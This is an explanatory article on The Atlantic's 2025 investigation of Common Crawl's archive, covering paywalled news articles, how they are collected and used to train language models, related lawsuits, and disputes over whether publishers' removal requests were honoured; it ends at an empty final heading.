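# The Atlantic's 2025 investigation of Common Crawl and paywalled news articles

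## What is Common Crawl, and what did The Atlantic report?

The Common Crawl Foundation is a small American nonprofit that has downloaded web pages in bulk since 2008 and gives them away for free. Its users were mainly researchers until about 2020, when companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) began relying on its archive as one of their main sources of training text. On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic, an American magazine, published an investigation by Alex Reisner into the news articles in that archive. Reisner reported that the archive held millions of articles that readers normally pay for, that articles stayed in it after publishers had asked for their removal, and that Common Crawl had misled those publishers. Rich Skrenta, who runs the foundation, denied the charges the same day. Publishers escalated the dispute with legal letters in 2026.

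Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 and still chairs its board. The Elbaz Family Foundation provides most of the money, according to Common Crawl. Elbaz had joined Google in 2003, when it bought his advertising-technology company. The Mozilla researcher Stefan Baack writes in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) that Elbaz left worried that Google's data would give it "a monopoly of innovation". Google could study the copy of the web it had made for its search engine, and Common Crawl was meant for graduate students and start-ups that had no such copy. Skrenta, who had created the search engine blekko, became executive director in 2023. The foundation had three employees when Baack studied it that year and has about 18 now.

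### How a web page gets into the archive

Common Crawl publishes its archive in instalments called crawls, about one a month. Each crawl covers far less than the whole web, because the foundation picks only a few billion addresses at a time from a database that held about 25 billion in August 2023.

To pick pages, Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. Each other site adds 1 to the score if it links directly, a half if the shortest route takes two links, a third if it takes three, and so on. Common Crawl then adjusts the score according to when it last fetched a page, so that it also collects new pages and those it hasn't fetched in a long time. The higher a site ranks, the more of its pages are included. A big newspaper should rank high because sites all over the web link to it. But Baack stresses that Common Crawl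 samples from each site and never copies one whole, so "millions of articles" doesn't mean any newspaper's complete back catalogue.

CCBot, the program that downloads the pages, first checks a site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. It then requests each chosen page from the site's server. Common Crawl's *CCBot*, a help page for site owners, gives the two lines that keep the program out of an entire site, one naming CCBot and the other disallowing everything. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it, and Common Crawl says that CCBot does. The New York Times and Facebook were already blocking most or all of their pages this way when Baack wrote.

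A publisher that adds those two lines to the file today keeps CCBot away from its pages only from now on. Pages that CCBot collected in 2019 are still in the 2019 crawls, and getting them out takes a separate removal request. Common Crawl also warns that other crawlers pass themselves off as CCBot, and it now runs the real one from network addresses that a site can verify. The name "CCBot" in a server's log is therefore weak evidence by itself that Common Crawl visited the site.

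Common Crawl saves each server's response in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. For a news article, it saves the page's HTML, including the text, but mostly leaves out images and styling. The HTML can differ from the page a reader sees, which matters a lot for paywalls. Common Crawl describes its WARC files as append-only and "immutable once written", which matters for removals. It also publishes a plain-text version of each crawl, so AI developers don't have to strip out the code.

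The latest crawl has 100,000 WARC files with about 22,000 pages in each, too many to search one by one for an article. The URL index makes articles easier to find by listing every page in the crawl in its own row. According to a guide to the April 2026 crawl from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, each row includes the name of the WARC file, the point in the file where the page's record starts, and the record's length. With those three values, anyone can download a single article without the rest.

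Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot gathered 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains between 6 and 19 November. The pages total 382 TiB uncompressed, or about 420 terabytes. About 768 million of the addresses were new, so CCBot had visited nearly two-thirds of the pages before.

Common Crawl says on its homepage that its archive holds more than 300 billion pages. That figure almost certainly counts many pages several times, since CCBot often revisits old addresses. Common Crawl also says it adds three to five billion new pages a month, which looks out of date because the crawls it has announced in 2026 range from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages.

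### What AI developers do with it

Developers filter the raw crawls into datasets before training language models, because the crawls are full of error messages, menus, duplicates, pornography and hate speech. Common Crawl leaves most of this material in on purpose so that researchers can use it, for example to measure hate speech.

The best-known of these is C4, which Google made from a single crawl in 2019. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, reports that Google removed duplicates, identified each page's language, and then judged quality mostly by rules of thumb, such as whether a page has punctuation marks and how many words and sentences it contains. An edited news article should pass these tests easily, whether or not it was paywalled. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, and DCLM, which a group of universities and companies released the same year, draw on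 many crawls and filter them more elaborately.

Baack found that developers usually took a filtered version that somebody else had published instead of doing this work themselves. An article can therefore go from a newspaper's server to Common Crawl, then into Google's C4, and then into a model whose developer has never dealt with the newspaper or with Common Crawl.

GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, is the usual example of this. According to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. It kept pages that resembled reference texts it considered high-quality, and it removed near-duplicates. The remaining text came to 410 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

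It's common to read that Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training data. The 60% is in the paper, but it measures something else. It is the share of training examples that OpenAI drew from Common Crawl while the model was training. As a share of the text that OpenAI had collected, Common Crawl was much bigger:

| Dataset | Tokens collected | Share of collected text | Share of training examples | Times through the dataset |
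|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages found through links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

The third column is calculated by division; the other figures are OpenAI's. Common Crawl made up 82% of the collection but 60% of the training text because OpenAI deliberately gave the sources it trusted a larger share of training than their size would suggest. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion came from Common Crawl. More than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was therefore never used, while Wikipedia was used more than three times. Baack and Common Crawl both put the archive's share of GPT-3's tokens at more than 80%, which is correct for the collection but too high for the text OpenAI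 used in training.

Neither percentage measures the share of news. The paper doesn't break down the 410 billion tokens by website, so readers can't tell from it how many came from newspapers, let alone from paywalled articles.

More broadly, Baack judges that generative AI in its current form "would probably not be possible without Common Crawl". This judgement is based partly on GPT-3 and partly on a count of models trained on the archive. Of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 (64%) had trained on some filtered version of it. The true number may well be higher, because some developers disclosed nothing about their data, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 2.

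That's good evidence that Common Crawl was very widely used, but weaker evidence that nothing could have taken its place. Google had its own copy of the web all along, and a company with OpenAI's backing could presumably have paid for one. Skrenta made the more modest argument to Baack that the pages are all on the web, but collecting a billion of them before you can even start is a lot of work. It seems safe to say that Common Crawl made the early models much cheaper and easier to build. Whether they would otherwise have come later, or only from the richest companies, is a guess, so Baack was right to say "probably".

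Developers have continued to train language models on Common Crawl since GPT-3. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on a newer filtered dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes test models trained on a blend that was 73% English Common Crawl. Nvidia fixed that share to compare filters, so it doesn't indicate how much Common Crawl data is used to train commercial chatbots. But *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the archive as foundational for training most language models.

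### The investigation

Reisner is a writer and programmer on The Atlantic's staff who founded AI Watchdog, the magazine's series on the books, films, songs and articles that AI companies train on. Several of the earlier investigations included a search tool that let people look for their own work in a dataset. The Common Crawl article ran under several headlines, so it is safest to identify it by author and date. Reisner lists it on a personal website as "Common Crawl Is Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work".

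It makes five main allegations:

- Common Crawl has collected millions of paywalled news articles, although its website said that it did not go behind paywalls.
- Articles remained in the archive after their publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove them.
- Common Crawl misled publishers about this; Reisner's own summary uses the word "lying".
- The archive has let AI companies train on this journalism without paying for it. The trade site PPC Land, in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon.
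- Common Crawl has taken donations from AI companies.

The archive could be full of paid articles without anybody having lied about it, and a false statement to a publisher is only a lie if the person who made it knew it was false. In its published reply, Common Crawl says the article contains "several false and misleading claims" and singles out the charge of lying.

Reisner interviewed Skrenta twice, read publishers' correspondence with Common Crawl, and wrote code to search the archive. The archive search is the easiest part for outsiders to check, because the URL index and the WARC files are free to download. Anyone with some programming skill can look for the same articles, as long as Common Crawl doesn't change the old files. Outsiders can't check the interviews and correspondence in this way. The allegation of lying depends mostly on those sources, because a search of the archive can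 show what is in a file but not what Skrenta or anyone else knew.

### The Atlantic's own interests

The Atlantic has a stake in this because its articles are in Common Crawl's archive, and it has asked Common Crawl to exclude them. It also sells access to its articles, which Common Crawl gives away. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that the magazine signed a multi-year agreement in May 2024 that lets OpenAI license its archive to train models. OpenAI's announcement, *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), adds that the magazine's articles will be discoverable in ChatGPT. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, also lists a deal between The Atlantic and the AI company ProRata.

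In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, argued that deals like the magazine's with OpenAI help to set a market and make The New York Times more likely to win its copyright suit against OpenAI. Willison explains that if training text has a market price, it's harder to defend taking it for free as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. A free archive of the same articles is bad for that market, so the magazine would gain if Common Crawl had to delete them. But the deal also makes OpenAI, one of the companies the article criticises, a paying customer of the magazine. These interests are a reason to treat the article's judgements about motive with care, but they don't affect what a search of the WARC files turns up.

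The Atlantic is also suing Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. On 13 February 2025 it joined Condé Nast, Forbes, The Guardian and other publishers in a copyright and trademark case against the company, according to a statement from their trade association, the News/Media Alliance. Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* (2025) reports the publishers' claims that Cohere's system will reproduce full articles on request and that it served summaries of paywalled ones. Nine days after Reisner's article came out, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the publishers' direct infringement claim over Cohere's outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025) reports that the judge also let their secondary infringement and trademark claims go ahead.

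## Does Common Crawl collect paywalled articles?

Common Crawl collects articles that readers have to pay for, often in full. It doesn't need a password because many news sites send the complete article to anyone who requests the page and rely on the visitor's browser to hide the text, which CCBot doesn't do. Reisner and Skrenta largely agree on how this works but disagree about whether it counts as going behind a paywall.

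### How CCBot gets the full text

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 1,500-word article behind a client-side paywall, which runs in the visitor's browser. A reader without a subscription and CCBot both request the page.

1. The newspaper's server sends both of them the same HTML. It contains all 1,500 words and a script, a small program for the browser to run.
2. The reader's browser begins to display the article, and the full text may appear for a moment.
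3. The browser runs the script, which finds no subscription and hides the text behind a request to subscribe.
4. CCBot never runs the script. It saves the HTML as it arrived, so all 1,500 words go into the WARC file.

*A Profile of Common Crawl*, a post by Nick Heer on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes Reisner explaining the mechanism in much the same way.

With a server-side paywall, the newspaper checks for a subscription before it sends the text. CCBot has no account, so the WARC file contains only what the newspaper sends any anonymous visitor, perhaps the headline, two paragraphs and an invitation to subscribe. CCBot works the same way with either kind of paywall, so how much of the article is archived depends on which kind the newspaper uses.

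Common Crawl's URL index lists a page the same way whether the record holds the whole article or just the opening. The index gives the length of each record, but length is a poor guide because so much of a news page is code. Someone has to open the record and read it to find out how much of the article is there.

On 30 October 2025, five days before Reisner's article, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published independent evidence that software can read text hidden in this way. For *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), CJR researchers asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. Both browsers retrieved it. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity chatbots, given the same prompt, answered that the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers.

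CJR gives two reasons for the difference. The AI browsers look to a website like a person using Chrome, so the block didn't stop them. The magazine also uses a client-side paywall, so the text was on the page behind the pop-up. This was a single article, and CJR didn't test CCBot, which, unlike the AI browsers, identifies itself and can be blocked by name. But the result confirms the most relevant part of Reisner's account, that the server sent the text before anyone paid for it.

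### How many articles?

Reisner estimates that the archive contains "millions of articles from news organizations around the world", including The Atlantic, Harper's, The New Yorker, The Economist, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times. For its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times counted at least 16 million records from its sites.

Neither number separates paywalled pages from free ones. A record is a saved page, which could be a subscriber article, a recipe or a page of headlines. It also isn't always clear which pages should count as paywalled, because many newspapers have let non-subscribers read a few articles a month for free, so one visitor could read an article that another couldn't.

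Reisner's list includes The Wall Street Journal, which is odd because CJR gives the Journal, along with Bloomberg, as an example of a site with a server-side paywall. If the paywall worked that way when CCBot visited, the archive should have only the openings of most of the Journal's subscriber articles. The Journal may have used a weaker paywall in earlier years, or some of the articles may have been free. A publication's presence in the archive doesn't prove that its subscriber articles are there in full.

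"Millions" is still quite believable. If only one in eight of the Times's 16 million records held the full text of a subscriber article, that newspaper alone would account for two million. Reisner also searched the archive himself instead of relying on experts' opinions, which Heer considers the best thing about the investigation. Getting a more exact figure would require randomly sampling records from each publication and checking how many contain a complete article that non-subscribers couldn't read at the time.

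### What does "behind a paywall" mean?

Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, wrote that CCBot collects "publicly accessible web pages", obeys robots.txt, and doesn't log in to websites or use "any method designed to evade access restrictions". Reisner agrees about the logins. Skrenta doesn't dispute in the reply that CCBot ignores paywall scripts, or that full articles end up in the archive as a result. Skrenta's statements could therefore all be true and Reisner's finding would still stand.

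Near the end of the reply, Skrenta goes further and says, "We do not scrape paywalled material." This claim is much harder to defend, because it is true only if an article stops being paywalled once the server has sent it to a non-subscriber. A reader who is asked to subscribe would surely call the article paywalled, even if the server had already sent it.

Common Crawl's defenders have a decent argument about method. They can say that a server that sends the full text to anyone who requests it has published it, and that CCBot takes only what any visitor's browser receives. Publishers also benefit from sending the full text, because search crawlers can then read it, which Heer points out helps with search engines. Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) notes that many newspapers let search crawlers read articles that human visitors can't,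 following Google's rules for paywalled content, so that the articles rank in results. A client-side paywall makes this easy, because the server can send everyone the same page without checking who requested it.

Publishers that don't want Common Crawl to collect their articles could block its crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt or, as Heer says, build a harder paywall. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg evidently operate successfully with one.

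The publishers' best answer is that a visible demand for payment sets the terms of access, even if it is easy to get round. Eggs at a farm stall with an honesty box are still for sale, though they are easy to steal. Letting Google read an article so that people can find it is also permission for that purpose only. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, argues this in a separate dispute with Brave, a browser and search company. Its *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) says that not objecting to search indexing "does not give Brave permission to resell that content to AI companies". Common Crawl gives its copies away instead of selling them, but the point about purpose still applies, because a search engine sends readers to the newspaper's site, whereas someone with the archived copy has no need to go there.

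Heer has some sympathy with this too. Publishers accepted these weak paywalls when it was mainly search engines taking advantage of them, but with AI such "reasonable trade-offs have, quite suddenly, become fully opened backdoors". Heer explicitly doesn't argue that it's wrong to call Common Crawl's copying a violation.

The honesty-box argument is weaker because CCBot doesn't run the script that displays the request to subscribe, so it never encounters the request. Publishers can partly address this by labeling their pages. Google's rules for paywalled pages rely on structured data, labels in the page's code that software can read and people normally don't see. A site that follows the rules therefore marks the article as not free in a form that a crawler could use, and CCBot saves the label with the rest of the page. Common Crawl could presumably look for these labels and skip the pages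 that carry them. Researchers could also use them to start counting the paywalled articles.

Reisner is right about what is in the archive, and Skrenta is mostly right about how it got there. "Publicly accessible" fairly describes what the server does, but describing an article that way misleads a publisher who wants to know whether Common Crawl has copied work the publisher sells.

### Is it illegal to get around a paywall?

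In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 has a rule against breaking digital locks, separate from the ordinary rules on copying. Under this rule, quoted in Duke Law's casebook chapter *Anti-Circumvention*, no person shall "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. A measure effectively controls access if a visitor ordinarily has to apply some information (such as a password), process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

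No US court appears to have decided whether the DMCA covers client-side paywalls. In *Yes, It’s Illegal to Cheat a Paywall*, Troupson (2015) argued that the statute does cover paywalls, but also described two competing interpretations of it.

Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, accused OpenAI of circumventing an access control by ignoring the robots.txt files on its sites. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces his reasoning that a crawler can reach the page "without taking any affirmative step" except disregarding the request.

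Ziff Davis tried to save the claim by adding allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt files and how the industry treats them. Judge Stein refused to allow the additions. *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces his opinion. Other federal judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but the comparison with a sign is hard to dismiss.

Common Crawl says that it obeys robots.txt, so the decision affects it mainly through the reasoning, which seems to favor Common Crawl. CCBot gets the article from a client-side site simply by requesting the page, with no password or special process. A publisher could reply that running the script is part of how the site ordinarily works, and that skipping it "avoids" or "bypasses" the paywall, both terms in the DMCA's definition of circumvention. Common Crawl would no doubt answer that CCBot ignores scripts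 in general, not to defeat paywalls.

The most helpful decision for publishers is probably one from 2026 about Google's search results. Reddit accused the data company SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated programs. According to *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court rejected the argument that a measure can't control access if human users still see the same content.

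But unlike SearchGuard, which lets people in and tries to stop bots, a client-side paywall stops only people. A publisher suing over CCBot would therefore have to persuade a court that the crawler circumvented a paywall that never blocked it.

Much could depend on the particular site's code. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed record companies to add a circumvention claim against Suno, an AI music company, over recordings it allegedly downloaded from YouTube. The judge postponed a final answer until there is "a developed factual record" of how YouTube's protections and the download tools work. The opinion appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026).

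Some lawyers think courts are already too generous with such claims. A guest post on Goldman's blog, *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”* (2026), criticises the court in another recent case, Cordova v. Huneault, for never asking what stops a plaintiff from turning any technological "speed bump" into a federal case. A script that hides an article after the server has sent it is a clear example of such a speed bump.

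### The newspapers' lawsuits against Brave

A court may soon have to consider newspaper paywalls directly. The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan on 2 November 2026, and the companies behind the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed a second suit the same day. Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, reports that both complaints make the same five claims: three for copyright infringement, one for unjust enrichment and one for circumvention under the DMCA. The circumvention claim targets a feature of Brave's browser.

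The feature is a setting called "Paywall blocker". According to the second complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), Brave promotes it as a way to "Bypass Paywalls". A browser setting can't easily reveal text that the server hasn't sent, so this claim is probably entirely or mostly about client-side paywalls.

The newspapers also say that Brave copies their articles into its search index and sells the text to AI companies. When the Times tested Brave's paid search service with one of its own stories, the service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words. Brave's indexing is closer to what Common Crawl does than the browser setting is, although the complaints say that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, while CCBot identifies itself. According to Rijo's account, however, the newspapers aimed their circumvention claim at a feature that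 exists to defeat paywalls, not at the index. That claim is much easier to argue than one against the index would be. The DMCA separately bans offering technology "primarily designed" for circumvention, and CCBot would be hard to describe that way.

Brave hadn't answered either complaint in court by 3 November, and no judge had ruled on the claims when Novaknown covered the case on 11 November. If the court finds that these paywalls effectively control access, publishers will also have one of the two elements they need for a circumvention case against crawlers. They would still have to show that a program that runs no scripts had circumvented a paywall. Their copyright claims against Common Crawl don't depend on this, because copying can infringe copyright whether or not a paywall controlled access.

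## Did Common Crawl remove articles when publishers asked, and did it mislead them?

Common Crawl stopped collecting new articles from publishers that complained, and it hid many of their old ones from its search tool. But it doesn't seem to have deleted any from the WARC files, which AI developers download. Some publishers believed it had because of what Common Crawl told them, so it did mislead them, though it's harder to say whether anyone there lied.

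### What Common Crawl told The New York Times

In July 2023 The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove the Times articles it had already collected. That November a Times spokesperson, Charlie Stadtlander, told Business Insider that the newspaper was "pleased that Common Crawl complied with our request". Digital Watch's *The New York Times successfully removed its content from major AI datasets* repeated this without qualification.

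Reisner later found many Times articles still in the archive. After learning of this in 2025, Stadtlander gave a more cautious account of the newspaper's position. According to PPC Land, Stadtlander said the Times understood from Common Crawl that "they have deleted the majority of the Times's content" and were still working on the rest. The Times was evidently relying on what Common Crawl had told it rather than searching the archive itself.

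Common Crawl's staff gave a different impression on their public forum in August 2025. Zhang (2025), an undergraduate, asked in *Questions on News Common Crawl data* how a research paper could have used Times articles from the archive when Zhang had found no subscription content there. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, answered that the Times had sent "a legal demand that we erase past crawls" and advised against using "any of the NYT data in our crawl". Skrenta agreed. Neither said how much Times material was left, but the warning suggests that some was.

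### What it told the Danish publishers

The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish media companies, made a similar request in 2024. On 2 September, it announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) that Common Crawl had stopped copying from the companies' sites and would review its existing datasets to remove their content. So the group knew that the old articles were still in the datasets and expected Common Crawl to remove them.

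In December 2024 Common Crawl's attorney wrote to the group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". PPC Land reports that other publishers received similar messages, in which the figure was 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

The date of the Danish request is slightly unclear. Thomas Heldrup, the group's head of content protection, showed Reisner an email exchange that began in July 2024. But PPC Land also reports that the attorney's December email came more than six months after the initial request, which would put the request before July. The group most likely made the request in June and followed it up in the emails from July onwards.

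### What Reisner found in the archive

Reisner found articles from both the Times and the Danish publishers in the archive. According to PPC Land, the storage system's logs showed that the archive's content files had not been modified since 2016. Common Crawl's search tool, which looks up sites in the URL index, returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although those crawls contained Times articles. It returned the same incorrect result for more than 1,000 other domains in several crawls.

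The articles Reisner found prove that Common Crawl hadn't removed everything, but it hadn't told the Danish group that everything was gone. If half of the Danish articles had been removed, Reisner would still have found the other half. The case against the percentages therefore depends mostly on the files' last-modified dates.

Common Crawl keeps its archive on Amazon's storage service, S3, which sets each file's "Last-Modified" date. AWS's *Editing object metadata in the Amazon S3 console* lists that date among the details users can't change. In AWS's *Is there a way to not change an S3 object's Last-Modified date*, an Amazon support engineer explains that S3 updates the date whenever somebody creates, updates or replaces a file. Common Crawl therefore can't remove even one article from a WARC file, which holds thousands of pages, without changing the file's date.

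Copying a file can reset its date, so a new date is poor evidence of a deletion, though an old one is good evidence that the file hasn't changed. Copying is probably where the year 2016 comes from. Agapiev (2016), in *s3://commoncrawl/ access denied*, noticed that September that the archive's old storage area no longer held all of the data, and Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel confirmed that the archive was moving to a new one. Files from 2013 would have received 2016 dates during the move, even if nobody edited them, unless Common Crawl used an Amazon feature that preserves the original dates.

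The dates are harder to interpret for newer crawls, because files from a crawl published in 2020 can't date from 2016. To tell whether those files have changed, you would have to compare each file's date with its release date. Without that comparison, you can't rule out that Common Crawl deleted half of the Danish articles from the newer crawls and left the older crawls alone. It could also have deleted entire files, which would leave no dates to check, although that would have destroyed thousands of unrelated pages each time. Neither seems likely given Skrenta's reply.

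### What "removed" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "removed", which can describe three quite different things that Common Crawl might do after a publisher complains:

| What Common Crawl does | What someone searching its site finds | What someone downloading in bulk gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stops crawling the publisher | Old articles but no new ones | All the old articles |
| Hides the publisher in the URL index | "No captures" | All the old articles |
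| Deletes the articles from the WARC files | Nothing, once the index is up to date | None of the articles, except in copies made earlier |

Hiding a publisher from the URL index doesn't affect bulk users, who don't need the index. With each crawl, Common Crawl publishes a list of all its WARC files. Common Crawl's *June 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016) explains that adding a short prefix to each line turns the list into download addresses. A developer who downloads every file on the list gets the Times along with everything else. Properly deleting a publisher's articles would also mean removing them from the plain-text version of each crawl.

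Hiding articles from the index makes it hard for somebody to find only those from the Times. But publishers were mainly worried about AI training, and AI developers download in bulk, so they don't need the index.

Hiding captures from the search tool can also mislead the publisher. A newspaper checking whether Common Crawl has honoured its removal request will probably search for its own address, see "no captures" and conclude that the articles have gone. It's not public whether the Times did this before it said in 2023 that it was pleased.

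### Skrenta's reply

Skrenta wrote that Common Crawl can't edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, he said, it keeps the publisher's pages out of later crawls and makes the old ones "inaccessible through our public tools and indices". Skrenta therefore concedes the most important part of Reisner's finding, that Common Crawl doesn't delete the old pages. His account also applies to the newer crawls, where the file dates are harder to interpret.

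Skrenta's published reply doesn't mention the 2016 dates, although PPC Land reports that it does and that Common Crawl attributes them to the design of its storage format. If Common Crawl never changes its files, the articles are still in them, so this explanation would be a weak defence.

Skrenta didn't mention the attorney's 50% email either. His closest response was that nobody at Common Crawl ever "claimed this work was instantaneous or complete". That is consistent with the email, which described the work as only half done, but it doesn't address the objection that apparently nothing had been deleted from the WARC files. According to PPC Land, Reisner asked Skrenta where the 50, 70 and 80% figures came from and got no answer.

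The explanation may be innocent. Each crawl has its own index, so Common Crawl might hide a publisher from one crawl at a time and report its progress. "50%" would then mean that it had hidden the publisher in half of the crawls, or perhaps had hidden half of the publisher's pages. This would fit the 1,000 domains for which the search tool gave wrong answers in several crawls. It's only a guess, but Common Crawl could easily confirm it, since Skrenta says that "every update is logged and timestamped". Even so, a rights group that asked for deletion and is told that half of its content "has been removed" will naturally think that half has been deleted.

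The reply is weakest on the "no captures" results. Skrenta argues that the search tool is not designed "for legal confirmation of every URL's removal status", and that a "no captures" result reflects "how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". His warning against treating a search tool as proof is fair, but he had just explained that Common Crawl makes pages inaccessible through its indices when publishers complain. If that's why a search for nytimes.com returned no captures, the result came from Common Crawl's own decision. "Stored internally" is also an odd description, since anyone can download the files.

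Skrenta denies that any of this is concealment. Hiding the pages may well have been an honest attempt to help publishers without deleting their articles. But a capture is a saved copy of a page, so "no captures" was false. A message such as "results withheld at the publisher's request" would have hidden the articles just as well without misleading anyone.

### Could Common Crawl delete the articles?

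Skrenta told Reisner that the WARC file format is "meant to be immutable. You can't delete anything from it." Common Crawl's website describes WARC files in similar terms. But never deleting anything is a choice about how to run an archive, and the format doesn't require it.

A WARC file is many separate records joined into one long file, according to the Bibliothèque nationale de France's *The WARC File Format (ISO 28500)*. ISO's official standard, *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), lists maintaining "data record integrity" among the format's purposes. That's a reason to keep each record intact, but it doesn't prevent a file's owner from making a new file with fewer records.

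*WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0* (Oury, 2009) gives advice from a group that included staff of the Internet Archive, the Library of Congress and the French national library. All its members came from institutions in the International Internet Preservation Consortium, which Common Crawl has since joined. The closest parallel to a removal request is the group's advice on archived pages that contain viruses. The group recommends against deleting such pages, because deletion damages the collection's integrity and authenticity, and because changing one record means indexing the whole file again. (Removing a record moves all the records after it, so the index would point to the wrong places.) But the group makes an exception for institutions whose security policies strictly forbid keeping viruses, which implies that deletion is possible.

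The same guidelines describe an operation called repackaging, in which an archive copies selected records from an old WARC file into a new one. Common Crawl could do something very close to what the publishers want by copying everything except the Times's pages into a new file, publishing it and withdrawing the old one.

Removing articles would be a lot of work. The guidelines give a standard size of one gigabyte for a WARC file, so Common Crawl might have to rewrite a gigabyte to remove one article, and then fix the index. The whole archive is more than 10 petabytes, or ten million gigabytes, and the foundation is small. It could collect requests and rewrite each affected file once, but requests from hundreds of news sites would still affect a great many files. Removing articles would also make studies based on a particular crawl harder to repeat.

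There are decent reasons not to delete articles, and Skrenta gives one when he says the archive's size makes "real-time deletion technically complex". But that only explains why deletion would be slow. It's hard to reconcile with Common Crawl telling Reisner that deletion is impossible, and telling publishers that it was 50, 70 or 80% done.

Skrenta also calls Common Crawl's approach "standard practice in large-scale web archiving". Oury gives this some support, listing blocking access to an infected page as one of the options. Blocking makes a page unavailable if an archive's readers can open pages only through its own viewer. But Common Crawl gives away the underlying files, so anyone who downloads them can still read the blocked page.

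Common Crawl's terms of use don't help its case either. News Media Alliance points out in *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Skrenta, that the terms reserve the right "to remove any Crawled Content at any time and for any reason". Lawyers write such clauses broadly, and a right to remove something doesn't prove that removing it is easy. Still, an organisation that couldn't remove anything would have little reason to reserve the right.

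### Did anybody lie?

The attorney's email was misleading on any ordinary reading. It was a lie only if whoever was responsible for it knew that the articles were still in the files and wanted the Danish group to think otherwise.

Common Crawl's leaders surely knew how their archive worked. It's hard to believe that Skrenta thought half of the Danish articles had been removed from files he considers impossible to edit. But he may not have seen the email, and the attorney may have passed on a figure without knowing what it measured. Nobody has published the internal messages that would settle this.

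The forum thread from August 2025 is some evidence that Common Crawl was not carefully hiding what it had kept. Lindahl and Skrenta discussed the Times's demand where any publisher could have read it, and their advice implied that the data was still there. But the Times still seems to have believed a few months later that most of its articles were gone, and a newspaper's lawyers would not expect to learn otherwise from a programmers' forum.

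The rising percentages are the most damaging evidence. A figure that goes from 50 to 70 to 80% suggests that somebody was tracking progress, whereas a single "approximately 50%" could have been a misunderstanding between a lawyer and an engineer. If nothing was leaving the WARC files, Common Crawl was either measuring how much it had hidden without making that clear, or making the numbers up. The first seems more likely, but it would still be a serious failure to be honest with publishers.

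According to Skrenta, Reisner wrote that Common Crawl "appears to be lying to publishers". Given the word "appears", that is a defensible reading of the evidence, though not the only one. Skrenta's denial, "We do not lie to publishers", might be true of Common Crawl's intent, but it doesn't explain the percentages. A court might not need to decide intent, because careless false statements can also be unlawful. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that lawyers for the trade body Digital Content Next have raised both possibilities, that the statements were deliberately false and that they were careless.

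### Has Common Crawl deleted anything since?

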